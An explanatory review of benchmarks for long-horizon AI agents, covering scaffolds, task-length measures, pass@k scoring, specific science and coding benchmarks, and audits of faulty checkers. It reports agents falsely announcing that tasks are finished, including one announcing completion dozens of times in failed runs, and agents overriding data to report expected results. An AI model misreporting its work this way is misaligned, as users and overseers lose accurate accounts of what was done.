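# Benchmarks for long-horizon AI agents: planning, self-correction and recovery

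## What a long task asks of an AI agent

In current usage, an AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task in text, writes an action such as a command or a search query, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or is stopped. Developers now give agents work that would take a skilled person days, such as porting a large program to another programming language or taking a biological study from raw sequencing files to tables of results. Benchmarks measure how well agents do such work, using fixed sets of tasks and a rule for scoring them. A long task requires more than answering separate questions correctly, because its steps depend on one another. An early mistake can spoil all the work built on it, and the agent will then finish correctly only if it notices the mistake and repairs the damage.

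The agent loop is only a few years old. In 2021 and 2022 researchers were placing language models in text games, where a model types commands and reads back a description of what happened. ALFWorld turned household chores into such a game, and ScienceWorld did the same for school science experiments. ReAct (2022) had the model write out reasoning before each action. In Reflexion (2023), after a failed attempt, the model also wrote a note on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Since then the tasks have changed more than the loop has. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth from tasks that take people minutes, in 2024, to tasks that take them 16 hours or more, in 2026. Its own benchmark has agents redo the computations of whole published biology studies, and it still runs every model in a ReAct loop.

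### The loop and its parts

An agent's underlying model is a language model, which only reads and produces text. The scaffold (many papers write "harness") is the software around the model that builds the prompt, passes the model's commands to tools, adds the results to the record and decides when to end the run. Tools are programs the agent may call to act on an environment, such as a file system, a database or a simulated laboratory. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with each step's reasoning, action and result.

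In *BixBench3*, the agent worked in a virtual machine that held an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data per task. It had five tools: a command line, Python, a text editor, a form for requesting web access and a command for submitting its answer. The scaffold kept all messages and outputs in the model's context window, the text a model can process at once, and compressed them when the window was 90% full. It ended a run after 24 hours or 5,000 messages. Koch and colleagues changed the model thirteen times and kept everything else the same.

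Studies differ on where the scaffold ends and the environment begins. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) assigns the tools to the environment, so that every agent it compares has the same ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the code that executes tool calls as part of the scaffold. A better search tool might therefore count as an easier environment in one study and a better scaffold in another. Either way, a score reflects the model, scaffold and tools together. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the model and scaffold together.

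The usual formal model of a long task is a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes acting in a world whose full state the agent cannot see. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) calls it a language decision process when the actions and observations are strings of text. The process has sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. An observation function determines what text the agent then sees, a reward function scores the move, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count. When an agent runs a piece of code, the state includes the file system, the installed software versions and the hardware, while the observation is only the message that the code prints. The agent can therefore miss the answer to a question because it has not opened the file that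 contains it.

One observation is rarely enough to act on, so the agent acts on its history. Ríos-García and colleagues write the rule by which it chooses an action, its policy, as

π_overall(a_t | s_t) = f( π_LLM(a_t | s_t), π_scaffold(a_t | s_t) )

Here s_t is the task prompt plus the history of actions and results up to step t. (They call it the state, though it is only the agent's record of the world.) The model's part governs the choice of each token, or word fragment, and the scaffold's part governs prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. Because the function f is unspecified, the equation doesn't show how much each part contributes. Ríos-García and colleagues investigate that experimentally by running the same models in different scaffolds. By contrast, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the policy with the model's internal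 parameters, so its notation has no separate term for the scaffold and attributes every bad choice to the model by definition.

### A misread column

Suppose a laboratory has deleted one gene in a group of mice and measured the activity of thousands of genes in these mice and in normal ones. It asks an agent which genes the deletion turns up or down, and which biological pathways they belong to. The sample sheet has a column named "group" with the values 1 and 2. The agent assumes that 1 marks the mice with the deletion, but a text file it has not opened in the same folder shows that 1 marks the normal mice. The analysis runs without crashing and finds several hundred significantly changed genes. The pathway table looks typical, but every direction in it is reversed.

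The example is invented, but this type of error is common enough that several benchmarks have a category for it. Koch and colleagues use ten tags for what went wrong in a run, including "input misinterpretation", which covers confused sample identities. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, has an error type for cases where the code runs but the agent misunderstands what a field or metric means. It separately records whether an error is new or inherited from an earlier task. *EpiBench* (2026) tests agents on data about how cells regulate their genes. Manual review of 25 evaluations for it found wrong units, wrong statistics and wrong layers of the data, which were often trivial as programming errors but determined the answer.

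Five behaviours determine how the mouse analysis ends.

Planning means choosing and ordering steps, such as reading the sample sheet, counting the sequencing reads, comparing the groups and looking up the pathways. A better plan would include reading the documentation before relying on a label, and running a check before the steps that take the most time or compute.

Tool use means picking a program and calling it correctly. The agent in the example may make a valid call to the statistics package and compare the two groups it meant to compare. It would then pass a test of tool use alone.

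Verification means that the agent checks its own work. One check is easy here, because mice without a gene should show almost no activity of that gene. If the results table shows the deleted gene as far *more* active in the supposed deletion group, the labels are swapped. The agent can check this without an answer key, but it has to think to do so.

Revision means changing a plan or conclusion in response to evidence. After seeing the odd value, the agent opens the text file and swaps the labels.

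Recovery means completing the task correctly after the mistake. The agent has to rerun the comparison and the pathway analysis that used it, and replace both files. If it corrects the gene table but submits the old pathway table, it has revised its work but not recovered. Recovery also covers faults the agent did not cause, such as a failed download. Self-correction is narrower and means finding and fixing one's own mistake, with or without outside feedback.

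In real runs, agents can show one of these behaviours without the others. Li and Ho (2026) found in *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of genetics problems from OpenAI, that models often notice a warning sign in the data but fail to take it into account in the analysis decision it affects. Stronger models differed from weaker ones more in acting on these signs than in noticing them. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) reports runs on deliberately corrupted biological data. In a single-cell task, the agent identified the corruption and stopped, as desired. In other tasks it flagged the corruption but continued, usually by looking for a workaround. In a cystic fibrosis task where the description of the samples was scrambled, it continued and delivered wrong results, which is similar to the case of the misread column. The single-cell case doesn't fit neatly with the definition of recovery, because the right response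 to a broken input is sometimes to leave the task unfinished.

### Three measures of length

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, so it is a property of the task, not the agent. They distinguish it from the length of a model's context window and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to another. An agent with a short context window can work through a very long task if its scaffold summarises earlier steps along the way.

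Counting steps is difficult because there is no agreed definition of a step. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, one action is everything the model writes in a single call. Ríos-García and colleagues count a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer as an action. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of microscope image analysis, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues log turns and tool calls only for diagnosis, because the definitions of both differ between the agents they test.

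Tokens are easier to count, but the total depends partly on how the scaffold handles memory. In a simple loop, the model rereads the whole history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 5 million tokens, though only 100,000 are new. An average attempt in *BixBench3* used 695 model turns and 102 million tokens, or nearly 150,000 tokens per turn. For most models, about 96% of the input came from a cache of text already processed.

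Human time, the hours a skilled person would need for a task, does not depend on the agent or its scaffold. It is also used to define the "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Its weakness is that someone has to measure or estimate the hours. The *February 2026 progress report* from METR, the evaluation group that computes time horizons, notes that the group's original tasks mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less. For longer tasks, benchmarks often rely on their authors' estimates.

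Different measures of task length can rank the same two benchmarks in opposite orders. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 large software projects, with a median of 2,347 steps and an average of 27.2 million tokens. It has over three times as many steps as *BixBench3* but about a quarter of the tokens, though the scaffolds differ and one figure is a median where the other is a mean. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each project, while the agents had between 2 and 10. The problems in *GeneBench-Pro* have a median of only six decision points, where a plausible wrong choice changes the answer, yet Li and Ho estimate that each problem would take 10 to 40 hours of unaided expert work.

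Even on a single task, the length of a run is hard to interpret. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of these changed anything outside the agent. It renamed a user account and sent a question to the wrong colleague, then spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. But a run can also be longer because the agent was careful. An agent that notices it has misread a column and redoes a comparison leaves a longer record than one that never notices.

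### Grading the result, the route and the consistency

Outcome grading scores a run only by the final state of the environment, not by the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Process grading scores the steps the agent took, often with another language model as the judge.

Outcome and process grading can both miss the misread column. If the laboratory asks only how many genes changed, swapping the two groups leaves the count the same, so an outcome grader passes a run in which the agent misread its data. If the laboratory asks for the direction of each change, the outcome grader fails the run without locating the cause. A process grader might still give the run high marks, because its quality control, choice of statistics and documentation could all be exemplary. Pan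 and colleagues score every run both ways, comparing its files with the published result and having a model judge the method against an expert's checklist. They found that the process score could not distinguish correct runs from wrong ones. This is a reason to doubt that process grades can replace an answer key, though they may still help to explain a failure. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reads trajectories partly because bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving it, in which case the pass rate alone would understate what the agent can do.

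Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built around customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 34.3%. Which number matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a good attempt. A programmer with a reliable test suite can run an agent three times and keep a version that passes. The laboratory with the mice has no such test, so if three runs produced conflicting tables, it would have to guess which one was right.

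The simple formulas hold only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. They then average over tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, its pass^3 would be 33% and its pass@3 would be 97%, but the measured values were 54% and 82%. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repetition changed its scores less than the formulas suggest. The average success rate can hide how successes are spread across tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same single-attempt rate, 29% and 28%, but over eight attempts Kimi K3's pass^k fell to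 zero and Gemini's only to 18%.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers who study agents often ask whether the "base model" limits what an agent can do, but they use the phrase for different things. Ríos-García and colleagues mean the underlying model, as opposed to the scaffold. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were finished products that had already been extensively trained. Elsewhere in machine learning, a base model is a pretrained model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the later stages that teach it to follow requests and reward it for success. In papers on training, "base" can mean whatever model the experiment started from. Narayanan and colleagues call the starting model in *Aviary*'s training procedure a "base LLM", although the one they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was already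 tuned to follow instructions.

To investigate whether an agent's underlying model limits it, experimenters can swap models and scaffolds on the same tasks. Whether the pretrained model limits the agent is a separate question. It depends on whether later training creates abilities such as checking and revising, or only makes the model do more often what it could already do occasionally. To answer it, experimenters need to compare the same model before and after that training. An agent's failures could come entirely from its underlying model and still be fixable with more training, in which case the pretrained model would not have been the limit.

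Researchers often use pass@k as evidence about what training could achieve, since it can reveal successes that a model reaches only rarely. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for software agents, the starting model solved 27.9% of tasks at the first attempt, and a version trained with a standard method solved 38.9%. Given up to eleven attempts, the starting model solved 61.1%, so there were many tasks it could already solve that training might help it solve more reliably. But a low pass@k doesn't show that training would fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after training. For example, Narayanan and colleagues used a small Llama model that could not produce successful trajectories of its own to learn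 from, so they first trained it on demonstrations. After further training on its own successes, and with a majority vote over several attempts, it outperformed both human experts and much larger models on questions about DNA cloning and the scientific literature.

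## Whole tasks in science and engineering, graded by result

The most direct way to test an agent on long work is to give it a whole task and grade the result. The method began in machine learning, where a program can score most results. MLE-bench (2024) entered agents in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for predictive-modeling competitions, and compared their entries with the human leaderboard. RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. PaperBench (2025) had agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and divided the work into 8,316 separately graded pieces. More recent benchmarks apply the method to biology, climate science and the social sciences, where the right result is harder to establish.

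### A broken microscope program

Many of these benchmarks use the same format as Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Merrill and Shaw (2025) released version 2.0 in November 2025, partly because some of the original tasks had stopped working. One required downloading a YouTube video, and YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Most runs on version 2.0 end within 20 minutes. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of 20 long programming tasks, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench use the same kind of environment for bigger jobs.

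*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 tasks in nine categories, including scientific computing, climate and energy, imaging, software and games. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that checks microscope images of cells. The repaired program should find the cells in each image, flag images with poor focus or artefacts, and report counts for each section of the image and each colour channel.

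The agent's only description of the goal is a written instruction. It uses a scaffold called Terminus-2 and works in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that holds the broken program, the images and the tools for the job. For 90 minutes it can open files, edit code and run the program any number of times. Across all tasks and models, runs averaged 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes.

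The agent can see some of the checks, which test that the commands run and that the output files have the right format, and include a few simple examples. These checks count for little of the score, most of which depends on hidden cases. For repair jobs like this one, the designers generate harder inputs, with renamed fields, missing values, added noise, or rotated and cropped images. An agent that fixes the program only for the images it can see will do badly, so it has to work out what else could go wrong.

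When the run ends, a checking program inspects the files, outputs and test results in the container. It gives each part k of the task a score r_k between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight w_k, and takes the weighted average:

R = (w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Some parts are all or nothing, such as whether a set of tests passes. Others earn proportional credit, such as for the share of hidden examples that the agent's program gets right. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. They admit a task only if their own solution scores 1.0 on the hidden cases, which shows that the task is solvable but not that the checker would accept every good solution.

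### Two failed runs

Suppose the checker for the microscope program had five equally weighted parts: reading the list of images, finding the cells, flagging bad images, counting, and handling unusual inputs. One agent's program can't read the list, so nothing after that works and R is 0. Another agent's program fails only on unusual inputs, so R is 0.8. Binary scoring records both runs as failures, while staged scoring also shows where each one failed, which helps anyone trying to improve the agent.

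The agent that scored 0.8 may have done less than 80% of the work, since the last part could be the hardest. The agent that scored 0 may have written excellent cell-finding code and lost all credit because of one wrong field name.

Most runs fall between these extremes. Of 782 runs on the original benchmark, 50 solved the task, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 earned partial credit. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10, though neither solved a task. On a task to build a program that generates test inputs for other software, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.94, just below the threshold.

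The gap between binary and staged scores is wider in the second version. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original tasks, repairs faults in them and adds 31 more. Thirty of the new tasks are "reconstruction" tasks, in which the agent sees how a scientific or engineering program behaves in six scenarios and has to write a program that also behaves correctly in three hidden ones. On these tasks the average binary score was 0.221 and the average staged score was 0.653. Li and colleagues regard the difference as progress that binary scoring doesn't count. That progress may not be useful to a user, because a half-repaired cell counter still produces wrong counts.

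Li and colleagues call their partial credit "process rewards", but the checker examines only what the agent has left in the container. The partial credit therefore still grades outcomes, in smaller steps, and an agent that finds a fix by chance gets the same credit as one that reasons its way to it.

### Time-outs and false finishes

Staged scores are more informative alongside a record of how each run ended. In the original benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted 660 unsolved runs by cause. In 518 of them (79%), time ran out while the agent was still working, and in 124 the agent stopped by itself. The rest were technical errors. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is finishing long work within the time allowed, and that agents often get the individual steps right. But a stuck run also continues until time runs out, so time-outs include failures of every kind. The timed-out runs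 were mostly far from done, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

The second version tests this more directly by allowing three hours and running the checker every 30 minutes. The extra time clearly helped, since 42% of solved runs reached the threshold after the first hour. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 7 of the 46 original tasks in 90 minutes. In three hours it solved 14 of 47, the original tasks plus one new one, though repairs to the tasks and a change in how runs end may account for some of the improvement. Its average score on the 33 unsolved tasks rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 between the first hour and the third, so even more time would probably lead it to solve some of them, but not most.

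A time limit partly measures how fast the provider serves the model. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3, and completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not wasting steps. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

Runs in which the agent stops early are better evidence of how well it checks its own work. In the original benchmark, Li and colleagues found 14 "false finishes", where an agent ended the run with a score of at least 0.75 but had not solved the task. Seven models did this on the same legal task, which has the agent advise on four matters using about 600 documents. They stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with roughly 20 minutes left. All seven may have missed the same errors, or the checker may have required something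 that the instruction did not make clear. The scores would be the same in either case. Other early exits were premature. When Kimi K2.6 stopped by itself, its average score was 0.11.

In the second version, the benchmark checks an agent's work whenever the agent announces that it has finished, and the agent must continue if the check fails. GPT-6 Astra first announced completion after a median of 7 minutes, while the tasks it solved took a median of 24 minutes. In runs that never passed, it announced completion an average of 24 times. Across all models, 92% of announcements came in runs that never passed.

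These false announcements may overstate how poorly the agent checks its own work, because the rule barely penalizes them and an agent may use them as an easy way to test its work. The first announcement is therefore better evidence of self-checking than the twenty-fourth. The rule also makes the final scores higher than they would be in ordinary use, where a person who believed the first announcement would get the unfinished version.

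### When the data support several conclusions

Scientific datasets usually don't come with a working program to compare against, as the microscope task does. BixBench (2025) gave agents nearly 300 questions about some 50 real biological analyses, and the best models of the time answered about 17% correctly. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) place BixBench among benchmarks that mostly test knowledge or single steps of an analysis. They wanted agents to work from raw data all the way to a conclusion without being told which method to use.

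The benchmark has 21 questions drawn from five studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. One question uses data from a study that grew human stem cells inside monkey embryos. The agent examines which signalling molecules and receptors the human and monkey cells produce, and decides whether one family of signals dominates the exchange between them. The correct answer is that no family clearly dominates, once the agent accounts for the direction of the signals and for how many molecule-receptor pairs the reference database lists in each family. An agent that skips these adjustments may be tempted to choose the family with the most matching pairs. Only 2 of 50 runs answered the question correctly.

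Diks and colleagues take a claim from the published study as a candidate answer. They try to reproduce it from the same files that the agent will receive, and drop it if they fail. Next they narrow the question and fix the vocabulary of the answer, so that the agent has to name, for example, a cell type, a gene and a direction of change. Some vocabularies include a label for "the data do not show what caused this". Reviewers add wrong options that correspond to common shortcuts, and the team reads runs from several families of models before settling the task. The final checker accepts listed synonyms, and accepts a correct answer however the agent reached it.

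This gives a stable grade, but Diks and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can make a valid claim that nobody anticipated and still fail. Their method also establishes only that the data support the answer, which could still be wrong about the biology. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), an earlier benchmark from the same company, LatchBio, has 24 questions about where different cells are in a tissue. The three best systems each passed 8 of 72 runs.

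Another solution is to simulate the data. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) argues that with historical data, a grade can depend on whether the agent chose the same defensible cutoff as the designer. The company therefore generates the data for its 129 genetics problems from causes it specifies, so the right answer is certain, which isn't possible with real cells. It adjusts each problem until reasonable differences in method still lead to an accepted number, and removes steps from the analysis to confirm that plausible mistakes lead to a rejected one. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems. However, simulated data contain only the complications that the designers thought of, and real data may have others.

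The third approach relies on work that people have already done. A replication tests a published claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had tried to replicate in SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team had stated in advance what would count as success, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met their criteria and 19 did not, so an agent can't do well by always confirming the paper.

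The agent extracts the details of the original study, searches the web for suitable new data, writes a plan, runs the analysis and gives a verdict. The designers supply the replication data for the analysis, so a failed search does not affect the later steps. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 claims and o3 on 26, while an agent that always answered "criteria met" would have agreed on 20. Both models scored about 95% on running the analysis, so that step does not explain the difference in their verdicts. The search was much harder, and GPT-5 found all the required data in only 3 of the 19 studies that tested the search.

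*ReplicatorBench* also awards partial credit, at 3,128 checkpoints, but its stage scores can mislead when an agent does the work at a different stage than the designers expected. GPT-5 scored 79 on design, below o3's 84. When Nguyen and colleagues read the runs, they found that GPT-5 tended to wait until the execution stage to inspect data and translate code. They describe this as a different way of dividing the task rather than a real failure.

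The right answer in *ReplicatorBench* is what one human team concluded from one new dataset, and another competent team might have reached a different verdict. To address this problem, the Center for Open Science, a partner in the project, is planning a benchmark on whether conclusions hold when agents analyse the same data in different, equally justifiable ways (*Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, 2026).

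### Current scores

Recent models appear on public leaderboards for two versions of Terminal-Bench, one in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table gives the best published result for each of the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best result | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 28.3% of tasks | Grok 4.5 | October 2026 | Li and colleagues |
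| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 48.1% of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.4% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | late 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| scBench-Long | 25.4% of runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Diks and colleagues |
| GeneBench-Pro | 31.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | June 2026 | OpenAI |
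| ReplicatorBench | 76.9% of verdicts | GPT-5 | February 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues |

These percentages are not comparable across rows. *ReplicatorBench* has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would be right about half the time, while a lucky guess on *scBench-Long* is unlikely. *ReplicatorBench* also has the oldest model in the table. GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original GeneBench, and later models do much better on genetics problems, so the February figure probably understates what current agents could do.

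The designers also choose how hard a benchmark is. For the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on draft tasks and adjusted them until they were challenging for it, then kept 46 of 120. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, after which, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported, no task remained unsolved. The team then released a harder set of 74. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the repaired version and 33.8% on the new one. A score near 30% may therefore mean only that the benchmark is new. For version 4.0 the team dropped eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time, and fixed 19 more.

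Comparisons between models on the same tasks are safer, but small samples limit them too. On *scBench-Long*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 14. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's pass rate runs from 16% to 37%, so its lead could easily be chance. Opus was also inconsistent, solving eight of the 21 questions at least once but only two in all three attempts.

Software tasks are easier for agents than science tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The average score across models was 0.73 for systems, performance and security, and 0.30 for scientific computing and simulation. No model solved 24 of the 77 tasks, and half of these were repair jobs like the microscope program. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sustained debugging. Another possible explanation is that the inputs are hidden, so an agent may debug everything it can see and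 still miss the fault that the checker tests for.

### The five behaviours in a final score

A final score is better evidence of tool use than of the other four behaviours. To earn credit for the repaired microscope program, an agent must have run commands and edited code successfully. The score is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent that finishes in time must have taken its steps in a workable order but could have found that order by trial and error.

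A pass does not show whether the agent verified, revised or recovered, because it might have made no mistakes or repaired all the ones it made. A failure is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have missed its mistake, or found it and run out of time. Regular checkpoints give a little more information. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 65 runs ended with a clearly lower score than they had at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where an agent can wreck its own position. The agents in those runs did not recover from the drop, though the scores don't show whether they noticed it.

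Diks and colleagues had four language models mark each run against a list of the decisions that mattered most. The models' marks correlated strongly with one another (0.90 on average) but only weakly with the final result (0.29). Passing runs averaged 76% and failing runs 59%. Fewer than half of the runs in the top tenth by mark had the right answer. The marks separated right from wrong runs somewhat better than the process scores in *BIABench*, which could not separate them at all, but not well enough to replace the final check.

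Designers can make a final score more informative by planting a fault that an agent has to find before it can succeed. One task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has seven Sudoku variants in which some of the given digits are wrong. The agent cannot complete a puzzle until it detects the wrong digits, so a solution is direct evidence that it verified the given digits.

*scBench-Long* includes a scientific version of this, similar to the misread column in the mouse experiment. Diks and colleagues swapped two cell labels, one for immune cells captured alone and one for those captured in a cluster with tumour cells, but left the measurements untouched. An agent could therefore discover the swap by comparing the labels with the measurements. Many models instead changed their result back to what is normally expected from the biology, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised.

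## Audits of the benchmarks: faulty tests, loopholes and noise

Benchmarks also contain unintended faults. For example, the checker may have been at fault in the legal task that seven models left unfinished. Researchers now audit benchmarks for such faults by rereading the tasks, rerunning the checkers and searching the logs of past runs. They have found single faults that raise or lower a score by around 30 points.

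### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist based on 17 widely used benchmarks and their own experience of building them. It rests on two conditions that must both hold for a score to measure ability. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means the checker passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

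In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should look up the rules and refuse. But the checker passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Other faults are harder to spot. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never the inputs' shape or memory layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, instead understated one agent's score on its browser tasks by 28 points, because websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

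Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers write a program to solve each task and investigate easy tasks that every agent fails and hard ones that every agent passes. They tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose checker looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run. Their corrections reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. Experts still have to apply the checklist by hand, and a benchmark can break again afterward, as OSWorld did.

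### Tests that are too strict or too weak

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a public software project and grades its fix with the project's own tests. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since given up on that set too, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and again found tests that were too narrow.

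OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks, and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

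The best models still pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so some of the 30% of tasks that are broken must be passable. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In other broken tasks, a model might guess a detail that the task description omits, or remember it from training.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. They generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests that reject them. Of the fixes from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 19.8% failed the stronger ones. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the leading agent dropped to fifth place.

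Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation. An earlier study of three agents, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that only 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. The agents and methods differ, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but some fixes that failed the stronger tests may have been correct.

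The number of faults found also depends on how auditors look for them. DeepSWE is a newer coding benchmark with hand-written checks for each task. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a language model read each task's description, reference fix and tests, and rated 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks good enough, compared with 461 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. *Veritas* (2026) ran altered solutions through the checkers and found that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks gave full marks to the reference fix with a piece missing. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Wu and Jiang, Microsoft, 2026) found 12 flawed DeepSWE tasks by examining failed runs, which can reveal a checker that rejects correct work but not one that accepts wrong work.

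### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and what happened to the scores after repair. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the checker disagreed. One task, about optimizing a database query, failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database file, although the instruction didn't forbid this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the computer's memory, disk or time allowance was too small. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

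Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The agents' scores shifted by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the checker was fixed, and more than half the time afterward.

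Terminal-Bench now uses software-style version numbers because outside changes keep breaking its tasks. The first number goes up when a change requires everyone to rerun their agents, and the second when regrading the old runs is enough. Readers can therefore tell which scores are comparable, but the new runs still cost money.

### Automated auditors and hidden choices in science tasks

Language models make large-scale audits practical. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to review 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and 25.7% for science tasks.

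These rates are approximate. When reviewers checked 56 of the major faults by hand, they fully agreed with 73%. The auditor also missed 7 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently fixed, in a test with an older model. The tool that Buchanan and colleagues used has similar limits. Of the tasks it flagged, 57% ended up in the repaired set, and it flagged 71% of the tasks in that set. Maintainers can use both tools to choose which tasks to check, but people still have to decide what to repair.

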